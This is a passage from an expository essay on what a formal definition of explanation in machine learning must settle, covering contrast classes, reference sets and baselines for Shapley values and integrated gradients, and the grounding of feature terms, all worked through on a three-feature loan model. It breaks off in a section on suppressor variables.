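# Formal requirements for a definition of explanation in machine learning

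## What a definition of explanation must settle

A machine-learning model is a function that a computer has fitted to data. It takes the features of a case, such as a loan applicant's income and debts, and returns an output, such as a decision to lend or not. In a large model, the function has so many parameters that nobody can tell from them why it returned a particular output. Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that tries to give people an account of why. It has many methods. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had worked with such methods, and whose answers covered 40 different ones. But the field lacks agreement on what these methods are supposed to produce.

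In practice, two explanation methods can give different answers about the same decision. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, and 21 of them had often run into this. One had seen a case where an applicant's bankruptcy pushed the model towards denying a loan according to one method, and away from denying it according to another. Krishna and colleagues then ran six popular methods on four datasets. On images, two of the methods ranked the regions almost identically (a correlation of 0.90), but on news text, most pairs of methods put the same word at the same rank for fewer than one in ten of the top eleven words. In 86% of responses to a separate online study, participants settled such conflicts by an arbitrary habit, such as picking a favourite method,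 or did not know how to settle them.

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, applied four explanation methods to the same model and the same person's record, and got markedly different rankings of the twelve features. They argue that tests can rule out a method that ignores the model altogether, but that nothing can show which of two reasonable methods is more correct, because there is no true explanation to compare them with. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, more charitably, that the methods often compute different quantities, so it would be strange if they agreed. But even if two methods compute their different quantities correctly, a definition of explanation must still settle which quantity explains the decision.

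The problem extends beyond methods that rank features. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), many incompatible accounts of the algorithm inside a network can fit the same behaviour and internal states.

The definition of explanation matters partly for legal reasons. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a case in which a mobile operator refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer has a right to an explanation of how the decision was made, and that handing over the algorithm alone does not count as one. A bank with such a duty has an interest in the outcome. Bordt and colleagues point out that if the bank can choose among explanation methods that give different answers, it may choose the answer that suits it.

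Few papers address the question of definition. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to sort 617 papers on explainability from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. It classified 77% as proposing a new method and 11% as giving any formal definition of what explainability should achieve. These figures are rough, since the team's own answers matched the model's 88% of the time in a spot check. Deep learning also advanced ahead of its theory, but Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that it had a clear sign of progress in its improving predictions, while explanation methods have nothing comparable. Naik and Turán (2020) make a more modest case for definitions in *Explanation from Specification*, arguing that even a definition that covers only restricted cases helps to show what algorithms can and cannot deliver. That would hold even if Murphy (2023), quoted in *Foundations of Interpretable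 Models* (2025), is right that no universal mathematical definition will ever exist.

### A loan model and some vocabulary

The terms are easier to pin down on a model small enough to check by hand. Suppose a bank's model looks at three yes/no features: whether the applicant's income is high (I), whether the applicant's debt is low (D), and whether the applicant has a guarantor, someone who promises to repay if the applicant cannot (G). The model approves the loan if income is high and, in addition, debt is low or there is a guarantor:

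f(I, D, G) = I and (D or G)

With 1 for yes and 0 for no, there are eight possible cases.

| I (income high) | D (debt low) | G (guarantor) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | reject |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | reject |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | reject |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | reject |
| **1** | **0** | **0** | **reject** (the applicant) |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | approve |

The applicant has a high income, high debt and no guarantor, so I = 1, D = 0 and G = 0, and the model rejects the application.

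The explanandum is what someone wants to explain. Here it could be this one rejection, the model's rejection of everyone with a low income, or the whole table. An explainer is a function that takes a model and a question about it and returns an explanation. The explanation is local if the question is about a single output and global if it is about the model as a whole.

Local and global answers can differ even in a model this small. Across the table, income matters most: the model approves three of the four cases with a high income and none of the four with a low one, whereas low debt only raises the approvals from one in four to two in four. But the model rejects this applicant whether their income is high or low, while switching the debt to low or adding a guarantor would each bring approval. If we score each feature by whether switching it alone changes the decision, the applicant gets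 0 for income, 1 for debt and 1 for the guarantor. A list that gives a number for the importance of each input feature is called a feature attribution. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, describe feature attribution as the predominant approach in XAI.

Everything so far describes the model f rather than lending itself. The model approves the same applicant once a guarantor signs, but the table does not show whether the signature makes the applicant any more likely to repay. Haufe and colleagues observe that people who use explanation methods to advise applicants ("increase your salary") typically assume that the change would lower the real risk of default as well as alter the model's output. Nothing in the model guarantees that the risk would fall.

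Inconsistent terminology adds to the confusion. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Sokol and Flach, 2021) lists seventeen terms, from "transparency" to "sensemaking", that researchers often use interchangeably without defining them. In interviews for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), seven of 15 practitioners considered "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeable. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds the same split among published authors. Below, "interpretability" has the broad meaning used in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which is the effort to work out what a model has learned and the reasons for its behaviour. Mechanistic interpretability, which studies a network's internal mechanisms, is one approach within that effort. An explanation is the specific output an explainer returns.

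### Replacing a vague concept with an exact one

In 1950, Rudolf Carnap gave the best-known account of how to replace a vague concept with an exact one, a procedure he called explication. The vague concept is the explicandum (which is different from the explanandum), and its exact replacement is the explicatum. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* sets out his four criteria for a good explicatum. It should be similar to the explicandum, exact, fruitful (people can use it to state general laws or prove theorems), and simple, though simplicity counts for less than the other three.

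An explicatum can meet these criteria to different degrees, and it can be less similar to the original concept if that lets it meet the other criteria better. For example, biologists stopped counting whales as fish because the narrower concept was more useful in their research, an example of Carnap's that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* repeats. There is also no single correct explicatum. Several can coexist for different purposes, so a search for a definition of explanation may produce more than one.

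Peter Strawson objected that replacing an everyday concept with an exact one changes the subject instead of solving the original problem. Carnap answered that many such problems arise because ordinary words are vague, and that they disappear or turn into better problems once the words are more precise. Strawson's objection has some force here, because a rejected applicant who asks "why?" has not asked for a number with attractive mathematical properties. Whoever supplies the number needs to argue that it answers the applicant's question.

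Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, contrast feature attribution with computability. In the 1930s several people independently formalised what it means for a function to be computable, and their definitions turned out to be equivalent, which is a good reason to think they had captured the intuitive idea. Feature attribution methods are all meant to identify the important features, but they give different results, so they cannot all be formalising the same idea of importance.

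A definition must also exclude something, though exactness arguably covers this condition. When the International Astronomical Union defined "planet" in 2006, it required that the body orbit the Sun, be nearly round and have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. This excluded Pluto, and people could argue about the definition because it had a specific consequence.

By contrast, Carl Hempel showed that several plausible assumptions about when evidence confirms a hypothesis jointly imply that every statement confirms every other. Carnap attributed this result to an ambiguity in "confirms", which can mean that evidence makes a hypothesis probable or only that it makes the hypothesis more probable than before. The word "explanation" may well be ambiguous in a similar way.

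The same demand applies to individual explanations. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation non-trivial if it lets the recipient rule out at least one candidate model that the prediction alone does not. In the loan case, three yes/no features allow 2⁸ = 256 different decision tables, and 128 of them remain for someone who knows only that the model rejected the case (1, 0, 0). The explanation "With low debt and everything else the same, you would have got the loan" fixes a second row and leaves 64. The explanation "You applied with a high income, high debt and no guarantor, and applications like that fail" leaves all 128, because it only restates the case and its rejection.

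Ruling out one candidate is a weak requirement, so Günther and colleagues also define a stricter one, that an informative explanation must narrow down how the model could behave on other cases. They prove that several popular methods fail the stricter requirement when the model may be arbitrarily complex. The same methods meet it once the recipient knows that the model is simple enough, for instance a decision tree of limited depth.

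### Definitions that sound right and decide nothing

Some published definitions of explanation are worded reasonably but exclude very little. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) defines an explanation of a model M as "a representation of M in a language L", for an audience and a purpose. "The bank uses a computer program" arguably meets this definition, since it represents the loan model in English, for the applicant, and can serve the purpose of ending the conversation. Under the paper's stricter second definition, a model is explainable only if some explanation of it is accurate, uses language the audience understands and achieves its purpose. How much this excludes depends mostly on what "accurate" means, and the rest of the paper's framework is an attempt to specify how accuracy could be verified.

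Naik and Turán report a definition from Guidotti and colleagues that requires an interface between model and user that is both comprehensible and "an accurate proxy of the decision maker". This comes closer to excluding some explanations. But the rules "approve if income is high and debt is low" and "approve if income is high and there is a guarantor" are both easy to understand, and each agrees with the loan model on seven of the eight rows. Both reject the applicant, but the first suggests that the reason was the debt and the second that it was the missing guarantor. The definition provides no basis for preferring either. Requiring perfect agreement would exclude both rules, and probably most short explanations of any large model.

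Sokol and Flach define explainability by its effect on the recipient, as technology "providing insights that lead to understanding". They want researchers to measure that understanding in the people who receive explanations, which is more than many papers attempt. But an applicant can feel that she understands the decision after reading either of the two seven-out-of-eight rules. To test whether she does, an examiner needs questions with right answers, and must therefore already know what a correct explanation would let her conclude.

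### Four requirements

A definition that could settle the applicant's case would have to do at least the following.

1. It names the reference set, meaning the alternatives (other inputs, outcomes or situations) relative to which something is explained.
2. It fixes what the terms of an explanation refer to, whether that is a column of data, something in the world or a concept in a person's head.
3. It requires an explanation to state or imply what would happen under changed conditions.
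4. It makes explanations testable, so that some possible observation would show a given explanation to be wrong.

The list draws on several literatures and is not an agreed standard. The first requirement comes from the philosophy of science. Bas van Fraassen treated an explanation as an answer to the question of why one thing is the case rather than certain others, and Naik and Turán build on his theory. The second is based on the complaint by Haufe and colleagues that many methods define the problem they solve. The third resembles a suggestion by the Court of Justice of the European Union to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. The fourth, that claims be falsifiable, is on a checklist that Moshkovitz and colleagues propose for explainability papers. Their checklist also asks for a clear real-world use and for tests with actual users, which the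 four requirements leave out. Someone who cares mainly about whether explanations help people act could reasonably start from those instead.

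## Explanations depend on a set of alternatives

"Why did Adam eat the apple?" could be at least three questions: why it was Adam who ate it, why he ate an apple and not some other fruit, or why he ate it instead of handing it back to Eve. "He was hungry" explains why he did not hand it back, but not why he chose an apple over a pear. Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Scientific Image*, credits this point to unpublished work by Bengt Hansson and concludes that "Why P?" is short for "Why P in contrast to the other members of X?", where X is a set of alternatives called the contrast class. Speakers rarely state the class because the context usually makes it obvious.

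Changing the contrast class can leave a question with no answer. Suppose a mother asks why her eldest son, alone among his brothers, has paresis, a brain disease that some people with untreated syphilis develop. "He had untreated syphilis" is a good answer. But if every member of his country club has also had untreated syphilis, that answer does not explain why he is the only member with paresis, and there may be no explanation.

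In van Fraassen's full account, a why-question has a third component besides the topic P and the contrast class: the kind of reason the questioner wants. Someone who asks why blood circulates may want to hear that the heart pumps it, or that it carries oxygen to the tissues. A rejected loan applicant might want to hear about her application, or about why the bank built such a model. The methods discussed below all answer in terms of the application's features, so the main thing left to specify is the set of alternatives.

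### What an answer has to cite

In *Causal Explanation*, David Lewis (1986) held that to explain an event is to give information about its causal history. If the question is contrastive, the information should not be something that would also have applied to the alternative. For example, Lewis visited Melbourne in 1979, rather than Oxford or Uppsala, because Monash University invited him. His fondness for good friends and plenty of trains also helped cause the trip, but it would have helped cause a trip to Oxford too, so it does not explain why he chose Melbourne instead.

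Peter Lipton's *Making a Difference* identifies a gap in Lewis's test. If Oxford had also invited Lewis, the Monash invitation would still pass the test, because it would still be a cause of his going to Melbourne and would not have been a cause of his going to Oxford. But it would no longer explain why he went to Melbourne rather than Oxford. Under Lipton's difference condition, an explanation of why P happened rather than Q must cite a cause of P, and nothing corresponding to that cause may have actually occurred in the case of Q. The Monash invitation therefore qualifies only if Oxford did not invite him.

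Lipton admits he has no principled definition of "corresponding". This is arguably a small problem for tabular data, because one applicant's debt corresponds to the other applicant's debt. It is harder to say what in one photograph corresponds to a given pixel in another.

The condition gives clear answers in the loan case. The model rejected the applicant (1, 0, 0), who has a high income, high debt and no guarantor. If she compares herself with an approved neighbour who has a high income, low debt and no guarantor, the difference is the debt. If the neighbour instead has high debt and a guarantor, the difference is the guarantor. Both are correct answers about the same rejection. Comparing her with a specific neighbour makes the question precise because it holds fixed everything the two applicants share, including things the questioner does not know about. "Why was I rejected rather than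 not?" is vaguer because she could have avoided rejection in several ways.

### Explanations that seem to have no contrast

Not all philosophers accept that explanation is contrastive. Dennis Temple (1988), in *The Contrast Theory of Why-Questions*, argued that the contrastive and plain readings are equivalent when properly understood. On his view, to explain "P rather than Q" is just to explain "P and not Q".

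Lipton replied with an example that Gijsbers (2018) examines in detail in *Reconciling contrastive and non-contrastive explanation*. Lipton went to see the play *Jumpers* while *Candide* was also on. His preference for contemporary plays explains why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but not why he went out at all. So it is possible to explain the contrast without explaining the plain fact that he saw *Jumpers*. Christopher Hitchcock got around this by explaining why Lipton saw *Jumpers* given that he saw one of the two plays. That works, but a definition along these lines still has to name the alternatives, because the condition "given that he saw one of the two plays" refers to them.

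Paul Humphreys raised the different objection that someone can ask why a piece of copper burned green without wondering why it was not red. Gijsbers answers that the questioner either has all the other colours in mind or wants to know everything that made a difference to whether there was a green flame. The second request is for a full explanation, and contrastive explanations are fragments of it. Nobody can give a full explanation of a real event, because it would have to cover the event's whole causal history.

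A model can have a full explanation in this sense. The eight rows of the loan table fully show how the decision depends on the three features, but a table for a model with 30 yes/no features would need more than a billion rows. Even a full explanation has a reference set, "all possible inputs", so the objection is not a reason to leave the set unstated.

Lewis's treatment of chance is a better reason for caution. He thought we can explain why a chance event occurred by describing its causal history, but can never explain why one outcome occurred rather than the other, since both would have had the same history. If a bank drew lots between two equally good applicants, it could tell the loser how she came to be in the draw, but not why the other applicant won instead of her. A definition should therefore let an explainer return the answer that nothing explains the contrast.

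### Making the reference set explicit

If an explainer takes only a model f and an input x, the alternatives are already fixed and the user cannot choose them. The explainer must therefore take the reference set R as a third argument, E(f, x, R), and the definition must specify how the explanation changes when R changes.

Miller (2021), in *Contrastive explanation*, sets out a definition from the philosopher Germund Hesslow that already has this form. A cause C explains why an object a has a property E, relative to a reference class R, if two conditions hold:

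1. every member of R would have had E if C had been true of it;
2. a would not have had E if C had not been true of a.

Let a be the applicant and E rejection, and let R contain a single approved neighbour.

- With the neighbour (1, 1, 0), high debt explains the rejection. The neighbour would have failed with high debt, and the applicant would have passed with low debt. The lack of a guarantor does not explain it, since the neighbour had none either.
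- With the neighbour (1, 0, 1), the lack of a guarantor explains the rejection and high debt does not.
- With the neighbour (1, 1, 1), neither is enough alone, because this neighbour would still get the loan after losing either advantage. "High debt and no guarantor" together do explain it.

A high income never explains the rejection, whatever R is, because the applicant would also be rejected with a low income. The first condition has to hold for every member of R, so adding members can rule out explanations but cannot add new ones.

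### Other outcomes and other inputs

The alternatives in these examples are other inputs, but people also ask about other outcomes. Miller distinguishes "Why P rather than Q?", where Q is a hypothetical outcome for the same case, from "Why P here but Q there?", which compares two real cases. Suppose a classifier labels a picture of a bird "crow", and someone asks why it didn't choose "magpie". A good answer would mention that the bird lacks a magpie's white colouring. The beak, feathers and wings do not explain the choice, because magpies have them too.

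Feature attribution usually sets the alternative outcome implicitly, through the choice of which number to break down. A classifier computes a score for each class, and an attribution typically breaks down the score of one class. If wings add three points to both the crow and magpie scores, they look important in an attribution of the crow score but get zero in an attribution of the difference between the two scores. Someone who asks why the classifier chose crow rather than magpie needs the attribution of the difference.

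Miller knew of no work in XAI on comparisons between two real cases, although some clinicians in an earlier study of a diagnostic system had asked for something close. They wanted to see past patients with similar symptoms whose diagnoses might have differed.

The loan model has only two outcomes, so the only possible contrast between outcomes is "rather than approved". That contrast doesn't specify which of the three approved inputs to compare the applicant with. An attribution method needs a specific input for the comparison, which can even be one that the model rejects.

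### Baselines and Shapley values

Integrated gradients is an attribution method for neural networks and other models whose output changes smoothly with the input. It compares the input x with a baseline x′. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, give the attribution to feature i as

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

The method moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, averages the output's sensitivity to feature i along the way, and multiplies this average by the change in the feature's value. The attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), so they explain the difference between two outputs. A feature with the same value in the baseline and the input gets zero attribution. If the baseline is an all-black image, every black pixel in the input gets zero, even if the classifier relies on it.

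The loan model has yes/no features and therefore no gradients, but Shapley values apply to it. They come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint project among its participants. Let v(S) be what a group S achieves. With n participants, participant i receives

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all groups S that do not contain i. Put another way, the participants join one at a time in random order, and each receives the average change that their arrival makes.

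To explain a model, we treat the features as the participants and the output as the proceeds. But a model that takes income as an input cannot run without it, so we have to choose how to define v(S) when income is not in S. The simplest choice is the model's output when the features in S take the applicant's values and the rest take the baseline's. The table shows this calculation for the applicant (1, 0, 0) and three baselines.

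| S | Baseline (1, 1, 1) | Baseline (0, 0, 0) | Baseline (0, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | f(1,1,1) = 1 | f(0,0,0) = 0 | f(0,1,0) = 0 |
| I | f(1,1,1) = 1 | f(1,0,0) = 0 | f(1,1,0) = 1 |
| D | f(1,0,1) = 1 | f(0,0,0) = 0 | f(0,0,0) = 0 |
| G | f(1,1,0) = 1 | f(0,0,0) = 0 | f(0,1,0) = 0 |
| I, D | f(1,0,1) = 1 | f(1,0,0) = 0 | f(1,0,0) = 0 |
| I, G | f(1,1,0) = 1 | f(1,0,0) = 0 | f(1,1,0) = 1 |
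| D, G | f(1,0,0) = 0 | f(0,0,0) = 0 | f(0,0,0) = 0 |
| I, D, G | f(1,0,0) = 0 | f(1,0,0) = 0 | f(1,0,0) = 0 |

With three features, the weight in the formula is 1/3 when S has no members or two, and 1/6 when it has one. For debt, the terms come in the order S = none, {I}, {G}, {I, G}. With the baseline (1, 1, 1), they are

φ_D = 1/3 (1 − 1) + 1/6 (1 − 1) + 1/6 (0 − 1) + 1/3 (0 − 1) = −1/2

The guarantor gets −1/2 by the same steps, and income gets 0 because the applicant and the baseline have the same income. With the baseline (0, 0, 0), every entry in the column is 0, so every feature gets 0. With the baseline (0, 1, 0), the guarantor gets 0, because neither has one. For income, the terms come in the order S = none, {D}, {G}, {D, G}:

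φ_I = 1/3 (1 − 0) + 1/6 (0 − 0) + 1/6 (1 − 0) + 1/3 (0 − 0) = +1/2

φ_D = 1/3 (0 − 0) + 1/6 (0 − 1) + 1/6 (0 − 0) + 1/3 (0 − 1) = −1/2

| Baseline | Model's decision on the baseline | Income | Debt | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | approve | 0 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| (0, 0, 0) | reject | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1, 0) | reject | +1/2 | −1/2 | 0 |

All three rows use the same model, applicant and formula, and the arithmetic is correct in each. The first row explains why the model rejected the applicant when it would approve someone with every advantage. In the other two rows, the model also rejects the baseline applicant, so there is no difference in outcome to explain. In the last row, the applicant's higher income and higher debt cancel out.

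Practitioners often justify Shapley values with a theorem that no other attributions have a certain set of attractive properties, such as giving equal credit to participants who contribute equally. The theorem applies only once v is fixed, and Sundararajan and Najmi argue that the many ways of choosing v make the uniqueness result "meaningless" for explaining models. They prefer the version with a single baseline and prove a uniqueness result for it, but the user still has to supply the baseline.

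### Many baselines at once

A common response is to compare the input with many cases instead of one. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, show that several popular methods differ only in the distribution from which they draw those cases, often called the background distribution. For these methods, as *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) also proves, the result is the average of the single-baseline Shapley values:

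φᵢ(f, x, R) = (1/|R|) × Σ φᵢ(f, x, r), summed over the cases r in R

This formula meets the requirement, since R is an explicit argument and its effect is clear, but R must still be chosen. If R contains all eight rows of the loan table, the applicant gets +5/24 for income and −7/24 each for debt and the guarantor. If R contains only the three approved rows, she gets 0 for income and −1/2 each for debt and the guarantor. The +5/24 comes entirely from comparisons with low-income applicants, all of whom the model rejects.

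Another choice is how to fill in the missing features. A marginal value function draws them from the background data regardless of the values in S, while a conditional one draws them only from cases that share those values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that the two agree only when the features are independent. That survey calls the marginal version "interventional", while *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) reserves the word for values that follow the data's causal structure.

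Merrick and Taly illustrate the difference with a model that recommends every male applicant for a job as a mover and ignores lifting ability. In their data, 10% of applicants are women who don't lift well, 40% are men who don't lift well, and 50% are men who do. The average output is therefore 0.9, and the output for a man who lifts well is 1. Under the marginal version, knowing that he lifts well leaves the average at 0.9, so the entire 0.1 difference is attributed to his being male. Under the conditional version, knowing that he lifts well raises the average to 1, because all the good lifters in the data are men. Each feature is then credited with 0.05, as if the model used both equally, which could hide its bias from an auditor.

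The conditional version also behaves oddly when data are sparse. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that if each of a person's feature values is unique in the data, the first feature to join already identifies that person. Whichever feature comes first gets all the credit, so on average all the features get equal credit. The comparison group also shrinks as features join, so the method doesn't compare the person with a single fixed set R.

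The conditional version still has a reasonable use. *InstaSHAP* (2025) favours it on the grounds that baseline and marginal methods overemphasise the model's algebra relative to the statistics of the data. Those statistics matter if an observer wants to infer the likely recommendation from an applicant's lifting ability. The marginal version seems better suited to an applicant who wants to know how the model treated her.

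### Good and bad choices

Some reference sets are bad because their members mean nothing. An all-zeros baseline is a common default, but *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) points out that the meaning of zero can be arbitrary. In the loan model, the bank recorded low debt as 1. If it had recorded high debt as 1 instead, the all-zeros baseline would have meant an applicant with a low income, low debt and no guarantor, which is (0, 1, 0) in the original coding. The attributions would have changed from all zeros to +1/2, −1/2 and 0, even though the model's output for every applicant would have stayed the same.

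The mean is not obviously neutral either, because anyone with an average income then gets an attribution of zero for income. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) observes that tabular data rarely have a neutral reference point, and that switching between zero, the mean and the median can fundamentally change the attributions.

Combining two people's features can also create an impossible applicant, such as a 20-year-old with 25 years of employment. The model gives an output for such an input, but nobody has reason to care about it. Conditional value functions reduce this problem but have the oddities described above. Even possible inputs may be irrelevant. Merrick and Taly warn that giving every possible input equal weight can fill the comparison with rare cases and mask how the model treats ordinary ones.

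Recent work mostly recommends choosing the baseline to suit the question and reporting it. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) applied integrated gradients to a network for the Lorenz-63 system, a simple three-equation model of convection. Using a second baseline changed which variables appeared to matter, and the paper concludes that neither result is wrong. It also used Shapley values with a background of real states close to the one being explained. This method still mixes values from two states, so it can produce a state that the system never reaches, but the mixture stays close to real ones.

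*OperatorSHAP* (2026), which covers networks that model physical processes, contrasts two baselines. A zero baseline measures a region's contribution compared with its absence, while a mean baseline measures the effect of its deviation from the average. Other methods, such as Expected Gradients, average over baselines from the data. *FRInGe* (2026) credits this averaging with making attributions more stable in practice, but an average can be stable even when it is taken over the wrong comparison group.

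A common test of attribution methods replaces the pixels ranked most important with some filler and measures how fast the model's score drops. This test cannot tell us which baseline to use, because the filler is itself a baseline. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that even for linear models, the best attribution method depends on the filler. Integrated gradients is among the best methods when the filler is zero, but other methods do better when it is random noise. In *OperatorSHAP*'s comparison, zero and mean baselines scored about equally well when each had its own reference.

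The choice of alternatives therefore has to come from what someone wants to know. In Lipton's example, a car belches black smoke. A complete list of the causes would include many that the engine also needs to run, but the owner wants to know why it is smoking rather than running normally. This suggests that the person receiving the explanation should choose the set of alternatives, or at least be able to change it. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) similarly calls for interactive methods that help people contest decisions.

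Few applicants could specify a background distribution, so the bank will have to offer a default. Recently approved applicants would be a sensible default, provided the bank states it and lets people ask for another. If the bank could keep its choice secret, it could compare the applicant with (0, 0, 0) and truthfully report that none of her features made any difference.

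## What the terms of an explanation refer to

Once the bank has named its reference set, its explanation might read "debt −1/2, guarantor −1/2". Here "debt" could stand for an entry in the bank's file, the money the applicant owes, or whatever she has in mind when she hears the word. The link between the terms of an explanation and what they stand for is its grounding. A definition of explanation has to specify this link, and whether an explanation counts as correct has to depend on it. If a column in the file comes to stand for something else, a correct explanation may become wrong, even though the function and the numbers are the same.

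### The same rule with a different column

Suppose the bank's software team replaces the guarantor column G with a new column E. E is 1 if the applicant has exactly one of the two advantages, low debt or a guarantor, and 0 if she has both or neither. In symbols, E = D xor G. The change loses no information, because anyone who knows D and E can work out G. The team also rewrites the model so that it makes the same decision about every person as before. The new rule is

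f(I, D, E) = I and (D or E)

which has the same form as the old one. If debt is low, the third column makes no difference to either rule, and if debt is high, E and G are equal.

The applicant has neither advantage, so E is 0 and her record is still (1, 0, 0). Someone who sees only the function and her record couldn't tell that anything has changed. But "change D alone" now means that she must both lower her debt and find a guarantor, because it takes her to (1, 1, 0), and a person with low debt and E = 0 must have both advantages.

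The Shapley values change too. The table compares her with two approved neighbours, both with a high income, so income always gets 0.

| Neighbour | Old record | Old attributions | New record | New attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low debt and a guarantor | (1, 1, 1) | debt −1/2, guarantor −1/2 | (1, 1, 0) | debt −1, E 0 |
| low debt, no guarantor | (1, 1, 0) | debt −1, guarantor 0 | (1, 1, 1) | debt −1/2, E −1/2 |

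The attributions change if we keep the same neighbour, but stay the same if we keep the baseline (1, 1, 1), which is now a different neighbour.

A clerk who has not heard about the change and still reads the third column as "guarantor" would predict every decision correctly, so testing her predictions would not reveal the mistake. But she would tell the applicant that the neighbour with the record (1, 1, 0) got the loan without a guarantor, when that neighbour has one.

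Ordinary data preparation often changes what a column contains. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) showed that steps such as sorting a continuous feature into bins can substantially change its importance under SHAP, a popular method for estimating Shapley values, even if the trained classifier stays the same. The effect on rankings may be smaller. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compared SHAP with LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model to the outputs around one input, and found that binning barely changed the order of the features. LIME relies on random samples, and running it again changed its ranking more than binning did. Binning also changes the numbers that the classifier receives, so a shift in the attributions can partly reflect a different input rather than a different description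 of the same one.

### Concepts and translations

What exactly makes "guarantor" the wrong name for column E? Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, offer a definition of "concept" that can answer this. It starts from a set of objects and a set of sentences, each of which is true or false of each object. For any group of sentences T, let β(T) be all the objects that satisfy every sentence in T. For any group of objects M, let γ(M) be all the sentences that are true of every object in M. A concept is a pair (T, M) for which

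M = β(T) and T = γ(M)

Mathematicians call a set of sentences and a set of objects a fixed point when the objects are exactly those that satisfy every sentence, and the sentences are exactly those true of every object. They use this name because going from the sentences to the objects and back returns the same sentences.

In the loan case, let the objects be the eight possible applicants and the sentences "debt is low", "debt is high", "there is a guarantor" and "there is no guarantor". Four applicants have a guarantor, and the only sentence true of all four is "there is a guarantor", so these four form a concept. Of the four applicants with E = 1, two have low debt and no guarantor, and two have high debt and a guarantor. None of the sentences is true of all four, so γ returns an empty set. Every applicant satisfies an empty set of sentences, so β returns all eight applicants rather than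 the original four. Column E is therefore not a concept in this vocabulary.

The six applicants with low debt or a guarantor also have no sentence in common, so they do not form a concept either, although a loan officer might well think of them as a group. They would pass the test if we added the sentence "there is at least one advantage" to the vocabulary, but E would pass too if we added "there is exactly one advantage". We can use the definition to check whether a term fits a vocabulary, but not to choose a sensible vocabulary. That choice has to come from the people who will read the explanation.

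Barbiero and colleagues call a translation from one set of terms to another sound if each term and its translation apply to the same objects. Translating "black" into French as "noir" is sound, but translating it as "un" (one) is not. A bank can likewise translate "guarantor" as "garant", but it can't soundly translate column E as "guarantor", because the person with the new record (1, 1, 1) has no guarantor. More exactly, then, a correct explanation should stay correct under any sound translation, but it may not under an unsound one.

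A definition of interpretability can become trivial if it does not restrict how terms are translated. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* first defines a function as interpretable if a user can translate its inputs, reason about them in her own terms, and reach the translated output. It then notes that any function is interpretable in principle under this definition, since we only need to find a suitable translation and way of reasoning. Requiring the translation to be sound rules out some of these combinations. Sound translation is one of four conditions in the later framework of Barbiero and colleagues; the others concern prediction, compression and the kinds of model a user can reason about.

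### Models without labelled columns

People can look up what a column in a loan file means, but an image classifier takes in pixels, and its internal variables have no labels. Barbiero and colleagues therefore argue that even a decision tree is not interpretable if it works on individual pixels. One remedy is a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts concepts that people have chosen, such as "red" or "round", and then bases its output only on those predictions. Developers train the model to match human labels for each concept. This gives its terms a meaning that others can check, although matching the labels well on those examples does not guarantee that the model will do so on unusual cases.

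For other networks, researchers often look for an internal unit that responds to some concept and then name the unit after it. Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, doubt that this works. They cite research in which units responded to a concept without playing the corresponding causal role. For example, removing a bird classifier's supposed wing unit makes little or no difference to how it classifies birds with different wings. They also point out that people share concepts partly because they need to communicate, and that most models have been trained without that need. This last argument seems weaker for language models, which learn from human communication.

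*Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) warns against assuming that part of a model is equivalent to a concept because the two are associated. It proposes that only the whole model be regarded as representing the world. On that view, we can ask what the whole model implies about birds, for example, but a single unit may not stand for anything. Explanations that map a network's activations to the variables of an algorithm face the same problem.

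### Features that help only by removing noise

Even when every column has a clear label, an explanation may be about the model or about the part of the world the model is meant to predict. Suppose the bank's model works out whether income is high from the applicant's latest monthly pay and the month of application. Everyone gets a €1,000 bonus in December that doesn't affect whether they will repay, so the model subtracts €1,000 from December pay and checks whether the rest is at least €3,000. The month improves the model's predictions, but people who apply in December are no more or less likely to repay than others.

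Statisticians call a feature like the month a suppressor variable. It is not associated with the target on its own, but it helps a model remove noise from a feature that is. Haufe and colleagues give a medical example in which a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model may need the patient's age to judge whether a reading is high.

They use a small mathematical example to study the effect:

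X = aZ + H, Y = Z, with a = (1, 0)

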